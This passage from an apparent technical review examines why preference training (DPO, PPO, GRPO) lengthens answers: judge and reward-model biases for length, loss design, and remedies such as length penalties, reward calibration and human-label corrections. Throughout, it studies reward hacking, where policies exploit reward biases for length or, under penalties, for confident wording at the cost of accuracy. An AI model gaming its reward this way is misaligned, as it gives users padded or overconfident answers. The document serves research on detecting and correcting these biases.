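The update pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up as strongly as it pushes the rejected answer's down, whatever their lengths. The remaining asymmetry, which Lu and colleagues describe, is that a longer answer contributes more tokens to the update.

That asymmetry does not lengthen answers when the labels favour neither longer nor shorter ones. With coin-flip labels, the updates towards the longer answer and away from it cancel on average, as they do for any other feature, and the margin stays near zero even if the longer answer has ten times as many tokens. The sum over tokens may, however, speed up the learning of a preference that the labels already contain.

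The argument covers only the two answers in the pair. The margin stays at zero if both become less probable by the same factor, and their lost probability has to go to other answers. In a toy example in *Rethinking DPO* (2025), DPO drives the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected answers towards zero. If the policy then moved towards answers longer than either, its output would get longer even with no length bias in the labels. But the algebra doesn't determine whether answers become longer or shorter.

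Experiments show that the choice of loss affects answer length, but they support different explanations. Liu, Bai and colleagues reduced the influence of tokens beyond the length of the shorter answer, and their policies' answers were 10% to 40% shorter than those of policies trained with ordinary DPO. *AIPO* lists two policies that other teams trained from the same Mistral model with UltraFeedback prompts and PairRM. Repeated DPO produced answers of 2,736 characters, compared with 2,163 for a method that pushes each answer's reward towards a fixed target. Other training settings may explain part of that difference.

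SimPO, another alternative to DPO, divides each answer's log-probability by its length. In repeated training by Shen, Wang and colleagues, it still produced much longer answers than the other losses they tested, which suggests that summing log-probabilities over tokens is not the main reason answers grow longer.

### Growth with and without a length penalty

Ordinary DPO can also greatly amplify a slight preference in the data. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on human labels from HH-RLHF and from a set of Reddit post summaries in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. The chosen answers in HH-RLHF averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7, but the trained policy's answers were about twice as long. They were longer still when $\beta$ was smaller, as the amplification formula predicts.

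The researchers then examined the implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times the change in an answer's log-probability during training. This reward had little or no correlation with length for answers from the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance for answers that the trained policy wrote. Preferences that look weak on the original pairs may therefore become strong on the answers that a later round would compare.

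*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used this implicit reward to label new pairs. A model already trained with DPO wrote several answers to each prompt, and the answers with the highest and lowest scores under its own implicit reward became the chosen and rejected answers. In the first round, the chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones, even though the UltraFeedback pairs used for the model's earlier training were almost balanced in length. Subtracting a per-character penalty from the reward made the chosen answers 21 characters shorter than the rejected ones on average. Because the labeller came from the policy itself, its preference could grow from round to round. A fixed judge's preferences don't change, though new answers may reveal one that was hidden before.

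Park and colleagues put the penalty in the DPO loss. They subtracted $\alpha|y|$ from the reward of an answer with length $|y|$, which leads to

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[g(x,y_w) - g(x,y_l)\big] + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\Big).$$

The length penalty $\alpha$ reduces the weight of pairs in which the longer answer won and increases the weight of pairs in which the shorter one won. If the longer answer wins a share $q$ of the labels and is longer by $d$, the reward difference that minimises the loss falls from $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ to $\log\frac{q}{1-q} - \alpha d$. In the worked example, an $\alpha$ of 0.5 per 100 words would exactly cancel the judge's preference for the longer answer. The penalty would also counteract growth in length from any other source, so stopping the growth wouldn't show that the judge's preference caused it.

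Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, tested this loss over three rounds of training. They started with OpenChat 3.5, a 7-billion-parameter model whose answers averaged 1,376 characters on AlpacaEval 2. In the first round, they trained it without a length penalty on answers it had not written, which GPT-4 had ranked, and the average rose to 2,058. In later rounds, the model wrote its own pairs of answers and a reward model, Starling-RM-34B, labelled them. Without the penalty, answers reached about 5,600 characters by the third round, compared with about 2,000 for GPT-4. With it, they averaged 1,938 in the second round and 2,045 in the third.

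The very long answers contained meaningless repetition and overcomplicated reasoning. The unpenalised policy that produced them still won 57.6% of comparisons against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, while the penalised policy won 50.3%. After adjustment for length, the rates were 45.5% and 50.5%. Compared with ordinary DPO, the unpenalised policy scored lower on Arena-Hard (18.1% against 22.1%) but had a higher length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 (45.5% against 29.6%), so repeated training improved some things while making the answers far too long.

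Answers grew by half in the first round, when the pairs came from other models, which doesn't fit the idea that growth depends on self-generated pairs. Other policies' answers barely grew longer when the policies trained on their own answers. In *DCRM* (2025), a Llama 2 chat model trained on pairs of its own answers ranked by a reward model, and its average output rose only from 1,502 characters to between 1,530 and 1,561.

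The starting model also seems to matter. When Lu and colleagues trained the Tulu 2 model on UltraFeedback, its answers grew from 262 tokens to 372 with DPO and to 400 with a version that repeatedly updated the reference model. Llama 3 8B Instruct started at 421 tokens and ended at 422 and 403 with the same two methods. The pairs stayed the same throughout, so Tulu's further growth can't have come from new, closer pairs. Shen, Wang and colleagues also found that stronger models generally had fewer length problems, although both versions of Mistral 7B they tested had severe ones.

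Most of this evidence doesn't come from a prompted judge labeling answers in repeated rounds. For new labels, *AIPO* used a trained ranker, the OpenChat experiment used a reward model, and Chen, Liu and colleagues used implicit rewards. GPT-4 labeled the UltraFeedback data, but only once.

### Length controls in newer training

Answers still grew longer with newer methods. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that repeated training with a learned preference model led to answers of 2,400 to 3,300 tokens by the third round, while length-adjusted win rates stalled. Answers stayed near 1,600 tokens with the paper's own method, which scores several dimensions of preference and rescales each separately so that none can dominate the total by growing larger.

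Developers now control length at several stages. Some, including the LLM-jp-4 team, filter the finished pairs by length. *CantoneseLLM v2* deliberately varied length when generating the candidates. For each prompt, the model wrote two answers with an instruction to be extremely detailed and comprehensive and two without it. The developers designated one group as positive and the other as negative in advance. They then ranked all four answers by a score that combined the judge's ratings with the language of the reasoning and the lengths of the reasoning and the answer, so length was part of the label by design, regardless of which answers the judge preferred.

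In *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026), the judge compares each pair of answers in both orders, and the method drops answers whose two verdicts conflict. It then adjusts the reward of each winning answer for its length, which is useful because keeping only consistent verdicts can strengthen a judge's preference for longer answers.

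*TELLER* (2026), a method for linking table entries to a database, changes the loss instead. It divides the log-probabilities of each reasoning text by the text's length. This alone does not address the risk that the chosen and rejected texts both become less probable, so *TELLER* also adds a term that keeps the chosen text probable. It generates new rejected texts after every update.

### Coin flips in place of the judge

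Researchers still disagree about why answers grow longer. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) attributes the growth after training on self-generated pairs to the reward model's preference for length. *ComPO* (2025) attributes it partly to noisy pairs. Its method, which handles noisy pairs separately, reduced a Mistral model's average answer length from 513 with DPO to 468. But the method also changed the training procedure, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the noise.

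*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) comes closest to testing the effect of the labels themselves. It compares a policy trained on labels that always favoured the larger model's answer with one trained on GPT-4o's labels for the same collection of answers. The policy trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers that were about 200 characters longer on average. This suggests that a judge's choices can lengthen answers even when the loss function stays the same. However, always favouring the larger model may also affect length, because larger and smaller models may write answers of different lengths.

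The coin-flip test proposed earlier could separate the causes if it used only pairs that people consider equally good and trained three groups of policies on them with the same DPO loss. The first group would learn from the judge's labels, the second from coin flips and the third from the judge's labels reversed. In the second group, the longer answer should win exactly half the time, so that chance doesn't introduce a preference for longer or shorter answers.

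If the judge's preference causes the growth, answers should get longer in the first group, stay about the same length in the second and get shorter in the third. If the loss lengthens answers by forcing similar ones apart, answers should get longer in all three groups. If both contribute, the difference between the first two groups would measure how much length the judge's choices add. Each group would need several runs with different starting conditions, since reward models trained on random labels can still favour long answers.

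*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) used a similar control for a different question. Its method gave more weight to responses that people preferred, and the control randomly reassigned those weights among responses to the same prompt. The model learned the preferences better from the genuine weights than from any of the 40 random reassignments. But every reassignment also made the model worse at predicting human responses than equal weights did. Random preferences can therefore change a model in a consistent direction, although this experiment didn't measure whether the model's answers became longer.

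The coin-flip comparison should begin with a single round on fixed pairs, because policies that write their own pairs soon learn from different data. In a second stage, each group would generate new pairs for several rounds, and researchers would record how often the longer answer won and how much the answers differed in quality. If the judge's preference for longer answers stayed constant while answers grew by a similar amount each round, simple compounding would explain the growth. If the judge chose the longer answer more often as the quality gap narrowed, even when the difference in length was the same, near-ties could be speeding up the growth.

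## What the remedies change, and what they show about the cause

A remedy is a good test of the mechanism if it changes only one step. If a judge's preference reaches the policy through near-ties, removing them from the training data should slow the growth in length, confidence or formatting, even with the same judge. Correcting every label for length is a broader test. Its success would show that the preference for length mattered, but not which pairs carried it into training.

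### Discarding close pairs

Developers rarely know the true difference in quality between two answers, so they usually discard pairs that the judge scored similarly. The earlier worked example shows why this can fail. Suppose again that the higher-scoring answer is always chosen and that length is unrelated to quality. The table shows how often the chosen answer is the longer one.

| Pairs kept | Quality spread of 1 | Quality spread of 0.1 |
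|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 58% | 88% |
| The half with the widest gap in judge scores | 62% | 99% |
| The half with the widest gap in true quality | 50% | 81% |

Filtering by the judge's scores makes the imbalance worse because the score gap includes the bonus for length, so a pair can look clear just because one answer is much longer. Filtering by true quality removes the imbalance when quality varies a lot, but it helps much less late in training, when even the half of the pairs with the larger quality gaps are close. This is a reason to limit differences in length as well, as the LLM-jp-4 developers did.

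A balanced set of labels is only an intermediate result. Researchers would still have to train policies on both sets of pairs and compare the policies' answers, as in the coin-flip test proposed earlier.

### Prompting the judge to declare more ties

Another option is to prompt the judge to declare ties and then discard those pairs. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, a September 2026 study, measured how such prompts affect the judge's other verdicts. One answer in each pair contained citation-like additions, such as source labels. In the first set of pairs, these additions were the only difference. In the second, the plain answer was slightly more specific, though people usually called the pair a tie. In the third, both answers reached the correct conclusion, but the answer with the additions omitted or weakened a step in the supporting evidence. Both annotators preferred the plain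 answer in 91 of the 100 pairs in this third set.

With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations in 86% of the pairs with equal content and 50.5% of the slightly unequal pairs, but in none of the pairs with the weakened step. Citations therefore decided many close verdicts but no clearer ones, as the judge formula predicts. Discarding the near-ties would remove most of the labels that citations decided.

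The researchers then tried several stricter prompts, which stopped the judges from choosing worse answers because of citations but also led them to declare ties when one answer was better. When told to put correctness first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the better answer in 71.5% of the weakened-step comparisons, down from 100% with the ordinary prompt, and DeepSeek V4-Flash did so in 79%. Both declared the rest tied. With the strictest prompt, which demanded ties, the figures fell to 11% for Claude, 15% for DeepSeek and 2% for GPT-5.5. The researchers included that prompt as a stress test, so the losses under the milder one are more relevant to normal use.

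When one answer was wrong, the judges still chose the correct one at least 93% of the time, so a check on obvious errors would not have revealed the problem.

Losing these distinctions could defeat the purpose of the filter. In the weakened-step pairs, the better answer is the one without citations, so labeling it as better trains a reward model to value sound evidence over the appearance of it. If the judge calls the pair a tie and developers discard it, the reward model can't learn from that example.

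The study also tested a two-step method called TRACE. One call to the judge turns each answer into a record of its conclusion, evidence and omissions, without the citation formatting, and a second call compares the records. With TRACE, the five judges tested chose the better answer in 96.5% to 100% of the weakened-step comparisons. The method costs more than five times as much as a single call. The first step may also do much of the judging, because it already notes missing evidence. The study examined labels and trained no policy, so it does not show whether better use of ties would reduce drift.

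### Subtracting the effect of length

Other remedies keep the close pairs and correct the reward. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that a reward is the sum of an answer's quality and a bonus that depends only on its length:

$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + h(|y|).$$

Here $r^*$ is the reward without the bias, $|y|$ is the answer's length in characters, and $h$ is the bonus. They estimate the bonus from the average reward of answers of similar length, using a regression that gives more weight to answers closer in length. With $\hat h$ as this estimate, the corrected difference between two answers is

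$$\hat\Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \big[\hat h(|y_1|) - \hat h(|y_2|)\big].$$

The method needs no new labels or training, but it needs many scored answers across the range of lengths and a bonus that changes gradually with length. It also assumes that, on average, longer answers are no better or worse than shorter ones.

That last assumption is the hardest to satisfy. In the worked example, suppose quality and length each have a spread of 1 and a correlation of 0.3. The average reward then rises by $0.5 + 2 \times 0.3 = 1.1$ for every 100 words, but the judge's bias accounts for only 0.5 of that. Subtracting the full 1.1 leaves a bias of 0.6 per 100 words towards short answers. Huang and colleagues include an adjustable constant for subtracting only part of the estimate in such cases.

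The correction raised RewardBench scores by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models. Applying it to the verdicts of GPT-4, a prompted judge, on AlpacaEval also raised the correlation between the resulting model ranking and a length-adjusted human ranking from 0.917 to 0.965.

Huang and colleagues also measured trained policies, so their study is more useful for explaining what caused the drift. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B each wrote five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts. A reward model, with or without a correction, picked the best and worst answer to each prompt, and the researchers used DPO to train each policy on its own pairs. The table shows average answer length in characters and length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for one of the two reward models they used.

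| Rewards used to pick the pairs | Llama length | Llama win rate | Gemma length | Gemma win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 1,967 | 23.9% | 1,521 | 47.0% |
| Original | 2,404 | 41.8% | 2,365 | 62.8% |
| With a fixed length penalty | 1,989 | 50.0% | 1,491 | 67.5% |
| Calibrated | 1,867 | 51.4% | 1,798 | 69.5% |

Every run used the same candidate answers and loss function, but calibration eliminated the growth in the length of Llama's answers and reduced the growth in Gemma's from 844 characters to 277. This is evidence that the reward model's preference for length, and not the DPO loss alone, caused much of the growth.

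The evidence is weaker because calibration did not make the rewards neutral. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues retested it on five reward models in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). Over all AlpacaEval answers, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the correlation became negative for all four state-of-the-art models, and for three of them it was stronger than before the correction. On the GSM8K arithmetic problems, the correlation was positive for all five models.

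The two measurements can disagree because some prompts need longer answers than others. DPO compares answers to the same prompt, so the calibrated rewards may have favoured shorter answers in Huang and colleagues' experiment too. In that case, the rewards would have offset growth in answer length from any source, including the loss. Because the correction applied to every pair, close or clear, it can't show that the preference came from near-ties.

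### Training pairs that separate length from content

A reward model can also learn to ignore length from pairs written for that purpose. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, first looked for preferences that depend on length. Suppose a reward model prefers the 160-word explanation of floating ice to a different 60-word answer. An editing model cuts the longer one to 60 words without changing its meaning, and the reward model compares the answers again. If it now prefers the other answer, its preference has flipped. Kim and colleagues made several such edits to both answers in each pair and calculated

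$$F(A,B) = \frac{\text{number of comparisons in which the preference flips}}{\text{number of comparisons with edited answers}}.$$

They classified a pair as length-biased if $F$ was above one half. They examined only pairs where the preferred answer was longer, and 47% of the 49,861 pairs met this test.

For these pairs, they added two kinds of training examples. In one kind, they kept the content but changed the length, as in the ice example, and labelled the other answer as better once the lengths matched. In the other, they kept the length but made the content worse, for example by removing details, and labelled the original as better. This produced about 412,000 training pairs.

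The method assumes that an editor can change an answer's length and content independently, and that a preference between two answers of equal length reflects their content. These assumptions are weakest for near-ties. If the reward model's scores for two answers differ by only 0.01, almost any edit could reverse their order, so a high $F$ could mean that the pair was close rather than that length decided it.

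On pairs where people preferred a much shorter answer, the reward model agreed with them 24.9% of the time before retraining on the new pairs and 49.3% afterwards. Its average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 48.6% to 50.6%. The retrained model no longer strongly preferred longer answers, but both of its scores are close to chance, so they don't show that it had learned to recognise quality.

The policies changed more than those scores suggest. PPO with the retrained reward model produced answers averaging 1,118 in length, compared with 2,048 for the original reward model, and the length-adjusted win rate rose from 19.0% to 37.2%. However, answers already averaged 2,061 before PPO, so training with the original reward model had not made them longer, even though that model strongly favoured long answers. The new pairs therefore shortened answers that were already long, and did not reverse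 growth caused by the biased reward. The study also excluded ties from both the diagnosis and the training data, so it doesn't test their role.

Developers can train judges and reward models on examples of several biases at once. Huang and colleagues compared ten reward models, including one trained this way, Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM. Its scores changed the least when a chatbot was asked to be brief or wordy. It also had the best result on 17 cases designed to expose length bias, choosing correctly in 14, although the same team built both the test and the model's training data. Such training covers only the biases its developers know about, and new exploits can follow, as in the evolving-penalties experiment.

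### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

Instead of naming the bias in advance, developers can have people relabel a sample of the judge's pairs and measure the difference. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, build this comparison into the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DDPO}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell_j(\hat z_j) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\big[\ell_i(\hat z_i) - \ell_i(z_i)\big].$$

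Here $\ell(z)$ is the ordinary DPO loss on a pair with label $z$, $\hat z$ is the judge's label, and $z$ is the human label. The first sum covers the $N$ pairs that only the judge labelled. The second covers the $n$ pairs with both labels and estimates how much the judge's errors distort the loss. The weights $w_i$ adjust for differences in how the two sets of answers were written.

In the ice example, the judge chooses the longer of two equal answers 62% of the time. If people choose it 50% of the time, the correction removes the extra 12 percentage points. But the estimate of this difference is noisy, with a standard error of about 3 points if people relabel 500 ties and their choices are unrelated to the judge's. More generally, the part of Xia and colleagues' error bound that depends on human labels grows with the square root of the rate at which people and the judge disagree. Disagreement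 is likely to be highest on near-ties, so correcting those labels takes more human work per pair.

The method also requires the human-labelled pairs to cover the kinds of answers that the policy writes. The weight $w_i$ compares how probable two whole answers are under two models, and for answers of several hundred tokens this ratio can become extremely large or small. If the policy later writes answers much longer than any in the human-labelled set, the method has no comparable human labels to correct them with. Xia and colleagues did not test for this problem in their main DPO experiments, because the relabelled pairs were a random 20% of the same data.

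Those experiments simulated a biased judge by flipping 40% of the labels at random. In a task that rewarded positive film reviews, the corrected policy beat the starting model 93.3% of the time, compared with 83.9% for ordinary DPO and 96.1% for a policy trained on the original labels. These results show only that the method can recover from random noise in the labels.

A further test used a more realistic judge. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters supplied the cheap labels, and one with 30 billion stood in for people. The two agreed on 62% of pairs. The correction raised the win rate from 72.3% to 79.1%, compared with 83.7% when the larger model supplied every label. The larger model also judged the final answers, so the result shows that the policy moved towards that model's preferences, but not that either policy became less wordy.

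Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, point out a cost of removing the bias completely. If the correction is exact on average, its random error usually can't fall below a level set by the number of human labels, however many AI labels developers add. Their method accepts some bias in exchange for less noise. It combines three estimates of the gradient, the direction in which training should change the model:

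$$\hat g = g^{n}_{\text{AI}} + \gamma\,\big(g^{n}_{\text{human}} - g^{n}_{\text{AI}}\big) + \tau\,\big(g^{N}_{\text{AI}} - g^{n}_{\text{AI}}\big).$$

The superscript $n$ marks the small set of pairs with both kinds of label, and $N$ the large set that only the AI labelled. The last term reduces noise without adding bias, provided that both sets are random samples from the same source. The bias that remains is $1-\gamma$ times the original. With very many AI labels, the best value of $\gamma$ is

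$$\gamma^* = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n},$$

where $B$ is the size of the AI labels' bias and $S$ is the part of the human labels' variance that the AI labels can't predict. The method adjusts $\gamma$ and $\tau$ during training. A large bias or many human labels bring $\gamma$ close to 1, while a small bias and few human labels leave most of the bias in place.

This rule minimises the error of each training step, but it doesn't necessarily prevent reward hacking. If $\gamma$ is one half, the reward for the longer ice answer falls from 0.5 to 0.25. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the share of long answers would still rise from 30% to 84%, compared with 98% without the correction.

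In their reward-model tests, Frankel and colleagues used four smaller models as labellers and human labels for 5% of the pairs. They report that the models' errors were concentrated on features such as verbosity and formatting. With the best labeller, their method reached 76% accuracy, compared with 71% when they pooled the two kinds of label and 66% with human labels alone. Even labels from a model with a randomly initialised scoring layer, which agreed with people half the time, raised accuracy from 66% to 71%. Those labels contain no information about quality, so part of the benefit may come from steadier training.

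ABC-Align also improved on the other methods when Frankel and colleagues trained policies with DPO and GRPO. But the DPO experiment used randomly flipped labels, and the study measured accuracy, not length or style, so it provides no direct evidence about whether the policy's answers drifted. Neither method removes preferences that the human labellers share with the judge.

### A length penalty that changed other behaviour

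Even a correction that works as intended can have side effects. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO, using an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and prompts from UltraFeedback. As in length-regularised DPO, they penalised length, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens. They repeated training four times at each setting. The table compares the results without a penalty and with the strongest one.

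| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

On the third measure, 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. The policy wrote shorter answers, as intended, but became more confident and gave fewer correct answers. Its accuracy on MMLU, where it only picks from given options, did not change, and its tendency to give in to users did not change significantly.

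Lamparth and colleagues call this pattern reward bias substitution. When a penalty lowers the reward for one feature, training can shift towards another feature that the reward model also favours. They cite evidence that reward models favour confident wording, and cutting hedges such as "this may depend on pressure" makes an answer both shorter and more confident.

The experiment doesn't prove that the reward model's preference for confidence caused the change. A length penalty would encourage the policy to drop hedges even if the reward model scored confident and hedged answers equally. Shorter answers may also leave less room to work out a fact before stating it, which could explain some of the fall in accuracy. Repeating the training with a reward model that is neutral about confidence would help separate these explanations.

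In the runs without a penalty, stated confidence and accuracy on open questions stayed at the level of the original model, so the penalty caused the harm, not reinforcement learning in general. This suggests that a policy does not exploit every bias in its reward by default. In Kim and colleagues' study, PPO also did not lengthen answers, even though the original reward model strongly preferred long ones. A policy may leave a bias unexploited because its answers vary too little in the favored feature, because another feature earns more reward, or because training ends too soon. But Leng and colleagues found that ordinary PPO made stated confidence less reliable, so the result depends on the models and the training.

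### Why tests on fixed answers miss the change

Developers usually test a correction on a fixed set of answers, checking that the reward no longer rises with length and that the reward model still picks the better answer. A correction that subtracts the measured effect of length is bound to pass the first check, because its developers estimated that effect on the same kind of data. But training leads the policy to produce different answers, in which features may occur together in different ways.

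A simplified case shows how this works. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features that follow normal distributions among the starting policy's answers, and $b$ is the weight on length. If developers remove that weight, the average confidence of the fully trained policy changes by

$$-\frac{b \,\operatorname{Cov}(\text{length},\,\text{confidence})}{\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is again the penalty strength and the covariance is the one among the starting policy's own answers. If length and confidence each have a spread of 1 and a correlation of −0.4, perhaps because long answers contain more hedges, removing a weight of 0.5 raises confidence by 0.2 when $\beta$ is 1 and by 2 when $\beta$ is 0.1. If the correlation is +0.4, confidence falls by the same amounts. The fixed collection has its own covariance, and its test results are the same in both cases.

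Lamparth and colleagues proved a general version of this. They constructed four starting policies for which every test on the fixed answers gives the same result, even if the tester knows each answer's true quality. After training with the same corrected reward, the four policies end in different outcome categories, which the table defines.

| True quality after the correction | Other surface features stay the same | Another surface feature changes |
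|---|---|---|
| Improves | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

The four policies end in successful mitigation, contaminated success, bias substitution and overcorrection. Tests that only check which answer scores higher also can't detect a change in the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward leaves the order unchanged but has the same effect on training as halving $\beta$.

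Lamparth and colleagues also proved that developers can tell the outcomes apart by comparing answers from policies trained with and without the correction, provided they measure true quality and every surface feature that matters. They recommend best-of-N selection or a short training run with at least two different starting policies, and tracking length, confidence and agreement with the user, though features that nobody measures can still change.

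Agreement with the user is on the list because it can also vary with length. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average, after allowing for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore encourage agreement, although it did not significantly increase it in their training runs.

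They then reviewed 30 published papers on reducing biases in preference training. None reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without replacing it with another or overcorrecting. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these, including Huang and colleagues' calibration, the fall appeared only in the retest. Another twelve reported better quality in the policy's answers but did not track the necessary range of other features, and the remaining thirteen did not measure the policy's quality. None of the 30 measured confidence in the trained policy's own answers.
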